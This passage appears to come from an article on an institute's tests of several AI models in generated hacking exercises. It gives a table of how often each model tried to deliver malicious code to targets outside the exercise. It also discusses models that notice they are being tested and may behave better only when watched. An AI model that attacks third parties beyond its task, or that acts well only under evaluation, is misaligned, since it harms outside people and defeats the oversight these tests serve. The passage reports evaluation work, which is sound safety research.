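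To see whether the incident was a freak result, the institute had an automated system write 100 different hacking exercises and ran eight models on each of them two to five times. It recorded how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in their reasoning when they didn't:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
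|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's record of zero attacks is not very reassuring. If it was stopped mostly by practical obstacles, it might attack where there are fewer of them.

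Another reason Astra's 32% is hard to interpret is that the model correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might be more careful with a target it believed was real, in which case 32% is too high an estimate for real networks. But in July, Mythos 5 wrote much the same about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat such failures as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

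A model that recognises a test of *alignment* has a reason to behave well, which distorts the result in the opposite direction. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. The fall from 60% to zero could therefore mean that the newer models are better aligned, that they are better at recognising such tests, or both. The institute could not distinguish between these explanations.

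Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs, three for each of 100 scenarios. That limits its failure rate on exercises written and presented like these to 1% if the runs are counted as independent, or 3% if only the scenarios are. Applying that limit to real security work assumes the model would act the same way there, and its frequent remarks about being tested are a reason to doubt that.
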